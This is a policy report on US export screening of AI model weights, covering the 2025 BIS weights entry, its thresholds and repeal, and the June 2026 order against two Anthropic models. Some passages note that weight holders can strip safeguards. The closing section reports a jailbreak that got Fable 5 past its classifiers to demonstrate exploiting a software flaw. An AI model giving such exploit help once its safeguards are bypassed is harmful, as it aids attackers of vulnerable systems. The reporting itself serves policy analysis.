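# Government Screening of AI Model Weight Sales, Licenses and Leaks

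## What model weights are and how they change hands

Governments have long controlled trade in technology with military uses. A company needs official permission to export certain machine tools or radar parts, and a foreign investor who wants to buy a sensitive firm may face a government review first. Officials and lawyers now argue over whether similar checks should cover model weights, the file of numbers that is the most valuable part of an AI system. A developer can sell that file along with the company, license it to a customer, publish it, or lose it to a thief. Screening means that officials review such a transfer before it happens and can refuse it or attach conditions.

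An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters and returns text, an image or an analysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses, describes how developers build a model in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Engineers first design the architecture, which is the set of operations and their arrangement, and write it into code. At that stage the program's output is close to nonsense. The developer then trains the model by feeding in large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Those numbers are the weights, and together with the architecture they make up the working model.

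Most of a model's value to someone copying it is in the weights. BIS explains that developers often document their architectures publicly, and that an outsider can reverse-engineer an undocumented one far more easily than train new weights. One model can also have several sets of weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the same department as BIS, lists the weights from initial training, the snapshots saved along the way and the weights of fine-tuned versions, which a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. A partner might receive only one of these sets.

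### Holding a copy and having access

Most people who use an advanced model never have a copy of its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back answers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that American labs have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models themselves and sold access. Such models are called closed-weight. If anyone may download the weights, the model is open-weight. An open-weight model need not be open source, since the developer may withhold the training code and data or restrict how the model is used.

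A customer with access to a model depends on its developer, who can close the account, watch for misuse and repair a flaw for every user at once. Someone who holds a copy of the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. They can retrain it for new purposes, including ones the developer forbids, and run it where the developer can't monitor it. They can also remove safeguards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of the limits on what a model will do reside in the weights, so whoever has the weights can strip those limits out and pass on an unrestricted version. A user who only has access can sometimes trick a model into giving a forbidden answer, but this doesn't alter the model.

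Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed-weight model through the API, and NTIA points out that customers can use this to get around safeguards. The weights still stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a legal control on weights alone would therefore miss ordinary users entirely.

### A one-terabyte model

Suppose a US company used 2×10^26 computing operations to train a closed-weight model with one trillion parameters (treated here as weights). That size is realistic, since *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describes a 1.2-trillion-parameter version of Gemini that Google reportedly adapted for Apple. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the 2025 US rule set its threshold for covering closed-weight models at 10^26 training operations, half the number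 used in this example.

If the company stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, the weights take up 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A line carrying 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second can transfer those 8×10^12 bits in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and a 10-gigabit line can do it in about 13 minutes. Real connections rarely run at full speed, and storing each parameter in 16 bits would double both times, but these estimates would still be the right order of magnitude.

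Training would take the company far longer, about 58 days of uninterrupted computing on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4×10^14 operations per second. That estimate excludes failed experiments and data preparation.

### How the weights can move

The simplest route is the sale of the whole company. The weights may not move, since the servers can stay where they are while the new owner decides who can access them. In 2024 the American chip designer AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish lab that trained language models. Silo had already published its Poro models, so AMD could have obtained those weights for free. A buyer of the hypothetical company would get weights that no outsider had.

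A developer could instead sell a copy of the weights as a separate asset and keep the original. No well-documented public example of this exists for a leading closed-weight model. Developers seem to prefer a license agreement, a private contract that lets a customer use or hold the weights on stated terms.

The clearest case of a customer-held copy is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced an agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from three national laboratories. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*,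 describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases.

Outsiders can't tell whether the best-known deal between two companies, Apple's with Google, ever gave Apple control of a full copy of Gemini's weights. In March 2026 The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data center facilities and could use it to produce smaller models, which suggests that Apple had a copy. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relays a Financial Times report that the companies had structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a license. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that in June Apple described the models it was shipping as its own, refined with Gemini's outputs. The type of contract doesn't settle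 the question, because a cloud contract could leave the customer with a copy and a license could grant only access.

Weights also move without changing owner. A US developer may keep copies in its own data centers abroad to serve foreign customers quickly, and BIS accepted that American companies may need to do so. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting models in use, notes that training usually happens on purpose-built clusters, while everyday operation tends to be spread across rented chips, shared data centers and scattered locations. Developers generally don't disclose which foreign buildings hold which weights, so this report has no well-documented example of a particular model at a particular site.

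Publication is the most visible way weights change hands. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. Most developers publish through hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which can take a file down. But the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party can stop the exchange.

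The last way weights change hands is theft, by an outside hacker or by an employee who copies them to a drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### The legal terms

US law classifies these movements using terms that predate AI. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS applies, an export is a shipment or transmission of a covered item out of the United States. The hypothetical company makes an export if it sends its terabyte of weights from Virginia to a server in Ireland, even though it owns both machines. Sending the file on from Ireland to Singapore is a reexport, a movement from one foreign country to another.

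A deemed export happens when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treats the release as an export to that person's country. Giving controlled weights to an Indian engineer in the company's California office could therefore count as an export to India, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident. It is much less clear whether answering a foreign customer's questions through an API is an export. Rozenshtein doubts it, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of software that stays on American servers.

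A control list is the government's catalogue of items that may need permission to export, with a code for each entry. An export license is that permission, and it is separate from a license agreement. A company that has signed a license agreement with a foreign customer may still need an export license before it sends the file. Model weights had their own entry on the US list from January 2025 until BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

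Investment screening is a government's review, on national security grounds, of a foreign purchase of a company or a stake in one. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this. Reviewers consider who will own or influence the business that has an item, even if no servers move, whereas export control officials consider where the item is going and who will use it.

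### The case for screening and the main objection

The argument for screening weights rests on three premises:

1. Weights are costly to make.
2. They are cheap to copy.
3. Nobody can recall them once they are out.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A copy of the weights is valuable because the recipient gets the model without the chips, data and months of work needed to develop it. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a rival state that stole the weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

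The second premise is that weights are easy to copy. A thief can copy a terabyte of weights in two hours over an ordinary business line, even if they took two months of computing to produce. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice. *CloakLM* adds that a competitor with a copy could serve the model to customers at negligible marginal cost. BIS was already trying to keep chips from reaching China through foreign subsidiaries. It judged the risk of diversion to be greater for weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once.

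Evidence for the third premise comes mostly from published models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or share it elsewhere. In a private transfer, a license agreement can require the customer to delete the weights when the contract ends, but the developer has no sure way to confirm that the customer kept nothing.

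Together, the premises imply that a government must raise any objection to a transfer beforehand. Supporters of screening argue that the decision should belong to a government because the developer, despite having strong commercial reasons to guard its weights, doesn't bear all the harm. BIS cited US intelligence assessments that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and strengthen cyberattacks. A company might sell its weights without accounting for these risks in the price.

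The main objection is that rivals will get equivalent ability anyway. They can train their own models, download open-weight ones, or use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes distillation as a growing worry for American developers. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed-weight models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) applies the objection to a US order that restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. The government lifted the order within three weeks, which Cody took as a sign of how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere.

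Someone who makes this objection can accept all three premises. The hypothetical company's weights may be expensive, easy to copy and impossible to recover once they leak, and a foreign laboratory that never obtains them may still have a nearly equal model some months later. The dispute is then over how much those months matter, and whether the foreign model would be capable enough for the uses governments fear.

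## How the 2025 US rule put model weights on the export control list

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of some closed-weight models to the US control list. The new entry was a small part of a long regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that dealt mostly with advanced chips. The entry stayed on the list for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it. The text is still worth studying in detail because BIS had to specify which weights count, who may hold them and what happens to modified copies, questions that most arguments about screening leave open.

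BIS controlled chips and weights together because controlling only one would leave a gap. A foreign laboratory would need thousands of advanced chips and several months to train its own weights. If the United States restricted the chips but not the weights, the laboratory could obtain trained weights and skip the training.

### Which weights the entry covered

Each item on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The number for model weights was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS defines a parameter as any value that a model learns in training.

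The operations are arithmetic steps. Developers had to count those used in the initial training and everything after it, including fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and sort data. BIS worked through a simple case, a single layer of a network with N learned numbers. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each number, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the numbers takes twice as many, 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and a training set of D pieces takes 6 × N × D.

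The hypothetical one-terabyte model described earlier has a trillion parameters and took 2×10^26 operations to train. If it uses every parameter on every piece of data, D is about 33 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The model would have crossed BIS's threshold halfway through training, at around 17 trillion tokens.

BIS anticipated that developers might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose the hypothetical company uses 3×10^25 operations to train a smaller model, mostly on its big model's answers. That is well below the threshold,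 but BIS would count at least 2.3×10^26. The same calculation applied to a competitor that distilled someone else's closed model, although it's hard to see how the competitor would have known what figure to add.

### Why 10^26

BIS treated training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a reasonable proxy for what the model can do. Researchers had found that performance depends heavily on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and that more compute generally produces a better model for a given architecture. The measure was also practical because developers set a compute budget before training, so they would know in advance whether their model would need an export license.

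BIS had two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, copies of models below that level were already on servers all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Second, government experts agreed that models at that level would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten US security. BIS cited no test of a model at that scale, and probably had few such models to test.

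Hooker (2024) had already argued against this kind of threshold in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss equally capable models. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, but ECCN 4E091 counted only training compute. BIS's own example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons, and such a specialized model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

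*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training, outsiders can check it, and it tracks general capability fairly well. BIS took a similar view when it promised to consider better measures as they became available.

This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is crude, but a weaker defense of ECCN 4E091, because BIS used the threshold for more than filtering. For recipients in most of the world, a count of 10^26 training operations led directly to a presumption that BIS would refuse the export, and the rule set out no test of what the particular model could do. A threshold that is wrong about a model does little damage if it only triggers an examination, but under this rule the error could have led to a lost sale.

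### How the line was to move

Beyond the 10^26 threshold, BIS also excluded any closed-weight model whose training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS assumed the developer would use the most efficient published training methods, and it compared performance using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

If someone published an open-weight model that would take 3×10^26 operations to match, the hypothetical model, at 2×10^26, would drop off the control list without any change to the regulation. If a better training method later cut the matching figure to 1.5×10^26, the threshold would stay at 3×10^26, since BIS specified that efficiency gains shouldn't lower it. Companies could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling.

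BIS reasoned that people intent on misusing AI would not steal or divert a closed-weight model when they could download a better one for free. It also wanted to spare developers the cost of protecting weights less capable than those already public. BIS left open-weight models out of the entry because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

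So the control was designed to delay the spread of each generation of models, an aim BIS described as "staged" diffusion. The length of the delay depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up with the leading models. Bengio and colleagues estimated that gap at less than a year in early 2026. At that pace, a typical leading model would have needed an export license for months rather than years.

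The moving line was flawed because the entry compared numbers of operations, while BIS's preamble described the exclusion as covering closed-weight models "less powerful" than the best open-weight one. A model can use fewer operations and still be more powerful, and BIS itself observed that closed-weight developers had unpublished techniques for getting more ability out of the same compute. A company with good enough techniques could have used 2×10^26 operations to build a model clearly better than the open model in the example, and the exclusion would have released it. A worse model would have stayed controlled if a less efficient developer had used 4×10^26 operations to build it.

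People who build on open-weight models got an allowance of their own. They could add training to a published model and keep the result private without bringing it under ECCN 4E091, as long as the extra work stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example that would be 7.5×10^25. (The preamble gives the lower figure as 2×10^25, an inconsistency that BIS would presumably have had to fix if anyone had relied on it.)

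### The license requirement and its exception

By default, a company needed a license to export or reexport weights covered by the entry to any country, including Britain and Canada, or to transfer them within a foreign country.

A license requirement for deemed exports could have made it difficult for American laboratories to employ foreign researchers, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or in 18 favored places. The exemption appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text in an online archive of AI policy. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of such a company in California could work with the weights without a license, though a short-term contractor might not have qualified.

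The rule also added no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs. BIS wanted foreign customers to be able to use the best American models while only approved parties held the weights.

When a company applied for an export license, the decision depended largely on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS presumed approval for recipients based in Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It presumed denial for recipients based anywhere else, though an applicant could try to overcome that presumption. BIS justified this strict policy by arguing that a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass them on.

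Companies in the favored places would seldom have needed to apply at all. A license exception is a standing permission to export without a license if certain conditions hold, and BIS created a new one called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). For weights, it had three conditions:

1. The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 favored places.
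2. The recipient was not located in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that BIS calls Country Group D:5 and that includes China.
3. The recipient stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's physical, network and personnel security standards.

The exporter also had to tell the recipient the item's ECCN. Chip buyers who used AIA had to sign a certification about what they would do with the chips, but BIS didn't require one from recipients of weights.

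### Weights made abroad or in a rented data center

A US control that covered only American models would have given foreign developers an advantage and missed foreign models that pose the same dangers. BIS dealt with this through a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that extends US export controls to things made abroad with American technology or equipment.

The foreign direct product rule for weights worked in two steps. First, advanced AI chips are often already subject to US controls, even when they are made in Asia, because the factory or the chip's designer relies on American technology. Second, BIS treated a foreign data center as a kind of factory, with the chips and servers as its major components and the weights as its product. If the chips fell under the listed control entries and the model met the description in ECCN 4E091, the weights were subject to US jurisdiction wherever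 they went.

A French laboratory that trained a closed-weight model in France, using 2×10^26 operations on controlled chips, would need permission from the US government to license the weights to a bank in Brazil. This would apply even if no American company took part and the file never entered the United States, and the government would probably refuse. The laboratory could send the same file to a German bank under license exception AIA if the bank's facility met the security standards.

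BIS specified that the rule still applied to weights after fine-tuning or quantization, which shrinks the file by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Cutting the hypothetical model from 8 bits per parameter to 4 would halve it to 500 gigabytes but wouldn't change its legal status. The French laboratory also couldn't do the last stage of training on uncontrolled chips and claim that it had made a new product. The rule didn't cover a model trained entirely on chips outside the listed entries, but BIS thought nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using ones based on US technology.

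BIS offered companies running large data centers abroad "validated end user" status, which let an approved company receive many chips without a license for each shipment. In return, the company couldn't train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the favored places. It could fine-tune one in other places if the work took no more than 25 percent of the original model's training operations. For the hypothetical model, that is 5×10^25 operations, or two weeks on the 100,000-chip cluster that trained it. Few customers adapting a model to their own business would come close to that. BIS based its separate allowance for open-weight models on the best published model, not the one being modified.

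The last part of the rule concerned American cloud companies. Suppose an Emirati company sets up a US subsidiary, rents chips in Texas and trains a model above the threshold. When training ends, the cloud company hands over the weights. They are still in the US, but the subsidiary can send them to its parent in minutes. BIS added this situation to its list of red flags, the warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If the customer did, the cloud company had to apply for an export license or tell the customer to get one. A cloud company that ignored the red flag risked being charged with aiding and abetting a violation.

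### One model and four recipients

This example assumes that the rule is in force, that the hypothetical US company stores its one-terabyte file in Virginia, and that no published model is good enough to raise the threshold above 2×10^26 operations.

If a Tokyo bank wanted its own copy of the weights, the export would require a license, even to Japan, unless an exception applied. The license exception AIA would cover the sale because the bank has its headquarters in a favored place, provided its data center met the security standards. The seller would tell the bank the ECCN and could send the file without waiting for BIS to review the deal. If the data center fell short, the seller could still apply for a license and expect approval. AIA would not be available if the bank belonged to a Chinese group, since BIS looked at the ultimate parent. The bank also couldn't simply pass the file to a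 Thai partner, because that would be a reexport to a company outside the favored places.

**An Emirati buyer.** A state-owned technology company in Abu Dhabi makes the same offer. The United Arab Emirates isn't on the list, so AIA is unavailable and BIS presumes denial. BIS made no middle tier for weights as it did for chips. The buyer could have obtained a fair number of chips, because BIS gave middle-tier countries an allocation and presumed approval up to that amount.

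In a July rule, BIS (2026) later moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, a set of close partners, and made its government and approved companies eligible for a broad license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. This wouldn't have helped the Abu Dhabi buyer, because ECCN 4E091 expressly barred using that exception for weights, and AIA had its own list of countries.

If the buyer instead tried to acquire the whole US company and left the servers in Virginia, the deal would fall under investment screening, not ECCN 4E091.

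Suppose an American cloud provider wants to keep a copy of the weights in its Abu Dhabi data center to serve customers in the region. This is an export, but AIA covers it if the right security is in place, because the provider is headquartered in the United States and the Emirates is not under an arms embargo. The state-owned company that couldn't buy the weights could then use the model through the provider's API.

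These two cases show that BIS was trying to control who held the weights, although it described its strategy as based on their physical location. Both copies would have been in the same city, but one would have been held by an American provider, which is within reach of US courts and can cut off a customer. BIS would have far less power over a foreign state company with its own copy.

If a company in Shanghai asked for a license agreement, AIA would be unavailable and BIS would presume that it should refuse an export license. A Singapore subsidiary of the company would be treated the same way. Even an American company couldn't use AIA to store the weights in China, because the exception excluded embargoed countries regardless of the recipient. On paper, the Shanghai and Abu Dhabi buyers faced the same presumption. The rule was blunt in treating a strategic rival and a security partner alike,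 and it left the officials reviewing applications to distinguish between them.

### From announcement to removal

None of these transactions ever went through the process. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies could use some of the new license exceptions immediately and did not have to comply with the restrictions until May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication. The security standards were to follow in January 2026. BIS accepted comments in the meantime, and its docket recorded 67 (BIS, 2025).

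On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI. In its press release, the department complained that the rule imposed burdensome requirements on American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Morrison Foerster notes that both industry and US allies had protested. These complaints were mostly about chips, where far more money was at stake, and they reveal little about the department's view of controlling weights.

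The government announced a rescission of the rule in May 2025 but did not repeal the regulation then, although many accounts say it did. The Commerce Department's own press release was unclear about this. The web version said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

The difference became a legal question when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review it. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then vote it down. Commerce argued that the press release wasn't a rule, because it only began a longer process and told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO accepted only part of this argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*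 (2026), its decision of May 12, 2026. It found that it was too early to review the planned rescission, which wasn't final, but that the decision not to enforce was a final rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

GAO based its reasoning on the policy's breadth. It had previously accepted agencies' choices about which violations to pursue first, but Commerce had told its staff to ignore an entire regulation for everyone. This suspended the license requirement for weights, just as a repeal would have. Commerce had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties." GAO took this as confirmation that the policy changed the position of outsiders and was more than an internal matter.

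The decision confirmed that ECCN 4E091 was still legally in effect a year after many people thought it was gone, but it didn't lead Commerce to start enforcing the rule. A company that exported covered weights in that period was breaking a regulation that the government had promised not to apply. Commerce had withdrawn a draft replacement in March 2026, and GAO knew of no formal step by the department toward rescinding the rule.

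The 2025 rule's half-repealed state also caused confusion about chip controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS had to issue guidance on May 31, 2026 to confirm that a 2023 chip control still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The 2025 rule had rewritten parts of the older controls, and it was unclear which version applied while BIS was not enforcing the newer one.

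BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) legally repealed the 2025 rule on November 19, 2026. Most of the new rule concerns chips, including new limits on overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. In its summary, BIS says that the repeal formalizes what it announced in May 2025 and that the 2025 rule was never enforced, but gives no separate reason for removing weights.

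However, Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It could have kept the weights entry too. Its choice not to is some evidence that the administration didn't want a standing list-based control on weights. But the administration may equally have seen no urgency, since it had already shown with the Anthropic order of June 2026 that it could restrict particular models without such a control.

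The 22 months provide little evidence about whether weight controls work, because there are no refused applications to study and no compliance costs to add up. Nobody knows whether the presumption of denial would have stopped a harmful transfer or only caused friction with a few allies. The lack of any confirmed disaster in that time doesn't prove that the control was unnecessary. BIS had assessed that developers were guarding their most advanced closed weights carefully, so a license requirement might have caught few transfers even with full enforcement. The episode is better evidence about drafting, because BIS showed that it could write a definition that a developer could apply to its own model, and the problems with the moving threshold are visible from the text alone.

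### Promoting exports of American AI

While ECCN 4E091 sat unused, the administration was working to export more American AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It directed the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program and invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. Each package was to include chips, servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government would support the chosen groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The aim was to get countries to build on American instead of Chinese technology by offering them all the components together.

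Export promotion and export control can coexist, and the order required packages to comply with existing controls. But the two policies were meant to prevent different things. The officials who wrote the 2025 rule feared that powerful models would spread to the wrong people, so they required a license everywhere and then made exceptions. The 2025 order was meant to keep other countries from adopting a rival's technology, and a presumption of denial for most of the world makes that harder by impeding sales.

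How much the rule would have obstructed the package depends on how the package delivers the model. If an American cloud company ran a closed-weight model for Indonesian hospitals in its own local data center, AIA would have allowed it, subject to the security standards. An open-weight model would have needed no permission. The conflict arises when the foreign government wants to hold a leading closed-weight model itself, perhaps because it fears that Washington could cut off its access. Under ECCN 4E091, a license application to export the weights to that government would have faced a presumption of denial. A program selling complete national AI systems is likely to meet customers of this kind.

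The administration still screens exports by destination. In a statement on the November rule, BIS (2026) repeated its commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from adversaries. The rule introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. For chips going to those five countries, BIS therefore still uses the owner's nationality to decide who needs a license, much as AIA would have done for weights.

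## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without using its control list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to the developer, Anthropic, on a Friday afternoon, and that night the company switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. Anthropic was not transferring the weights to anyone, but BIS could use the same kind of letter to stop a transfer under a sale or license agreement. With ECCN 4E091 gone, such a letter is probably the most direct export control BIS has left for that purpose.

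Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs an export license for a named item or transaction, even if the item isn't on the control list. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

A list entry such as ECCN 4E091 applies to everyone, and any developer can check its own model against the published definition. An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it, takes effect immediately without public rulemaking, and usually stays confidential unless someone leaks it. BIS can name a specific model without defining what makes a model dangerous, and a competitor with an equally capable model can keep selling its own.

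The main advantage of a letter is speed. If BIS learned that the hypothetical company with the one-terabyte model was about to send its weights to a buyer with links to Russian military intelligence, a letter could make the shipment illegal the same day. But BIS would have to hear about the sale first, whereas a list entry obliges the seller to come to the government.

Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that each order becomes a precedent, and that enough of them can gradually add up to a rule nobody proposed or debated.

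### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models up to 30 days before release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) observes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Anthropic launched the two models on June 9. They share the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

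Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed.

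The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the terms. Anthropic needed an individual license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered transfers to foreign nationals in the United States on work visas, but not to green card holders.

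Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. An IP address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and many people use a model through another company's software. A complete shutdown was nevertheless Anthropic's choice of how to comply. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says it may also have served a political purpose.

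Over the next two weeks Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick left Fable 5 out, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes some sense as screening, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

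Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models and their safeguards when a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. The June 12 letter had restricted two models based on users' nationality, whereas the settlement also covered future models and dealt with testing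 and safeguards.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The government published no technical account. Its position is known mainly from officials' remarks and from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as summarized by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards), and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

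Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

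Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this account, but it named the models it had compared, and the government said nothing as specific publicly. If a Chinese model could do the same work, denying Chinese intelligence Fable 5's ability to do it would have achieved little.

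But that argument applies only to the technique in the report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from those abilities. The company also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. An official who saw a bypass within days of the launch could reasonably have worried that others would follow.

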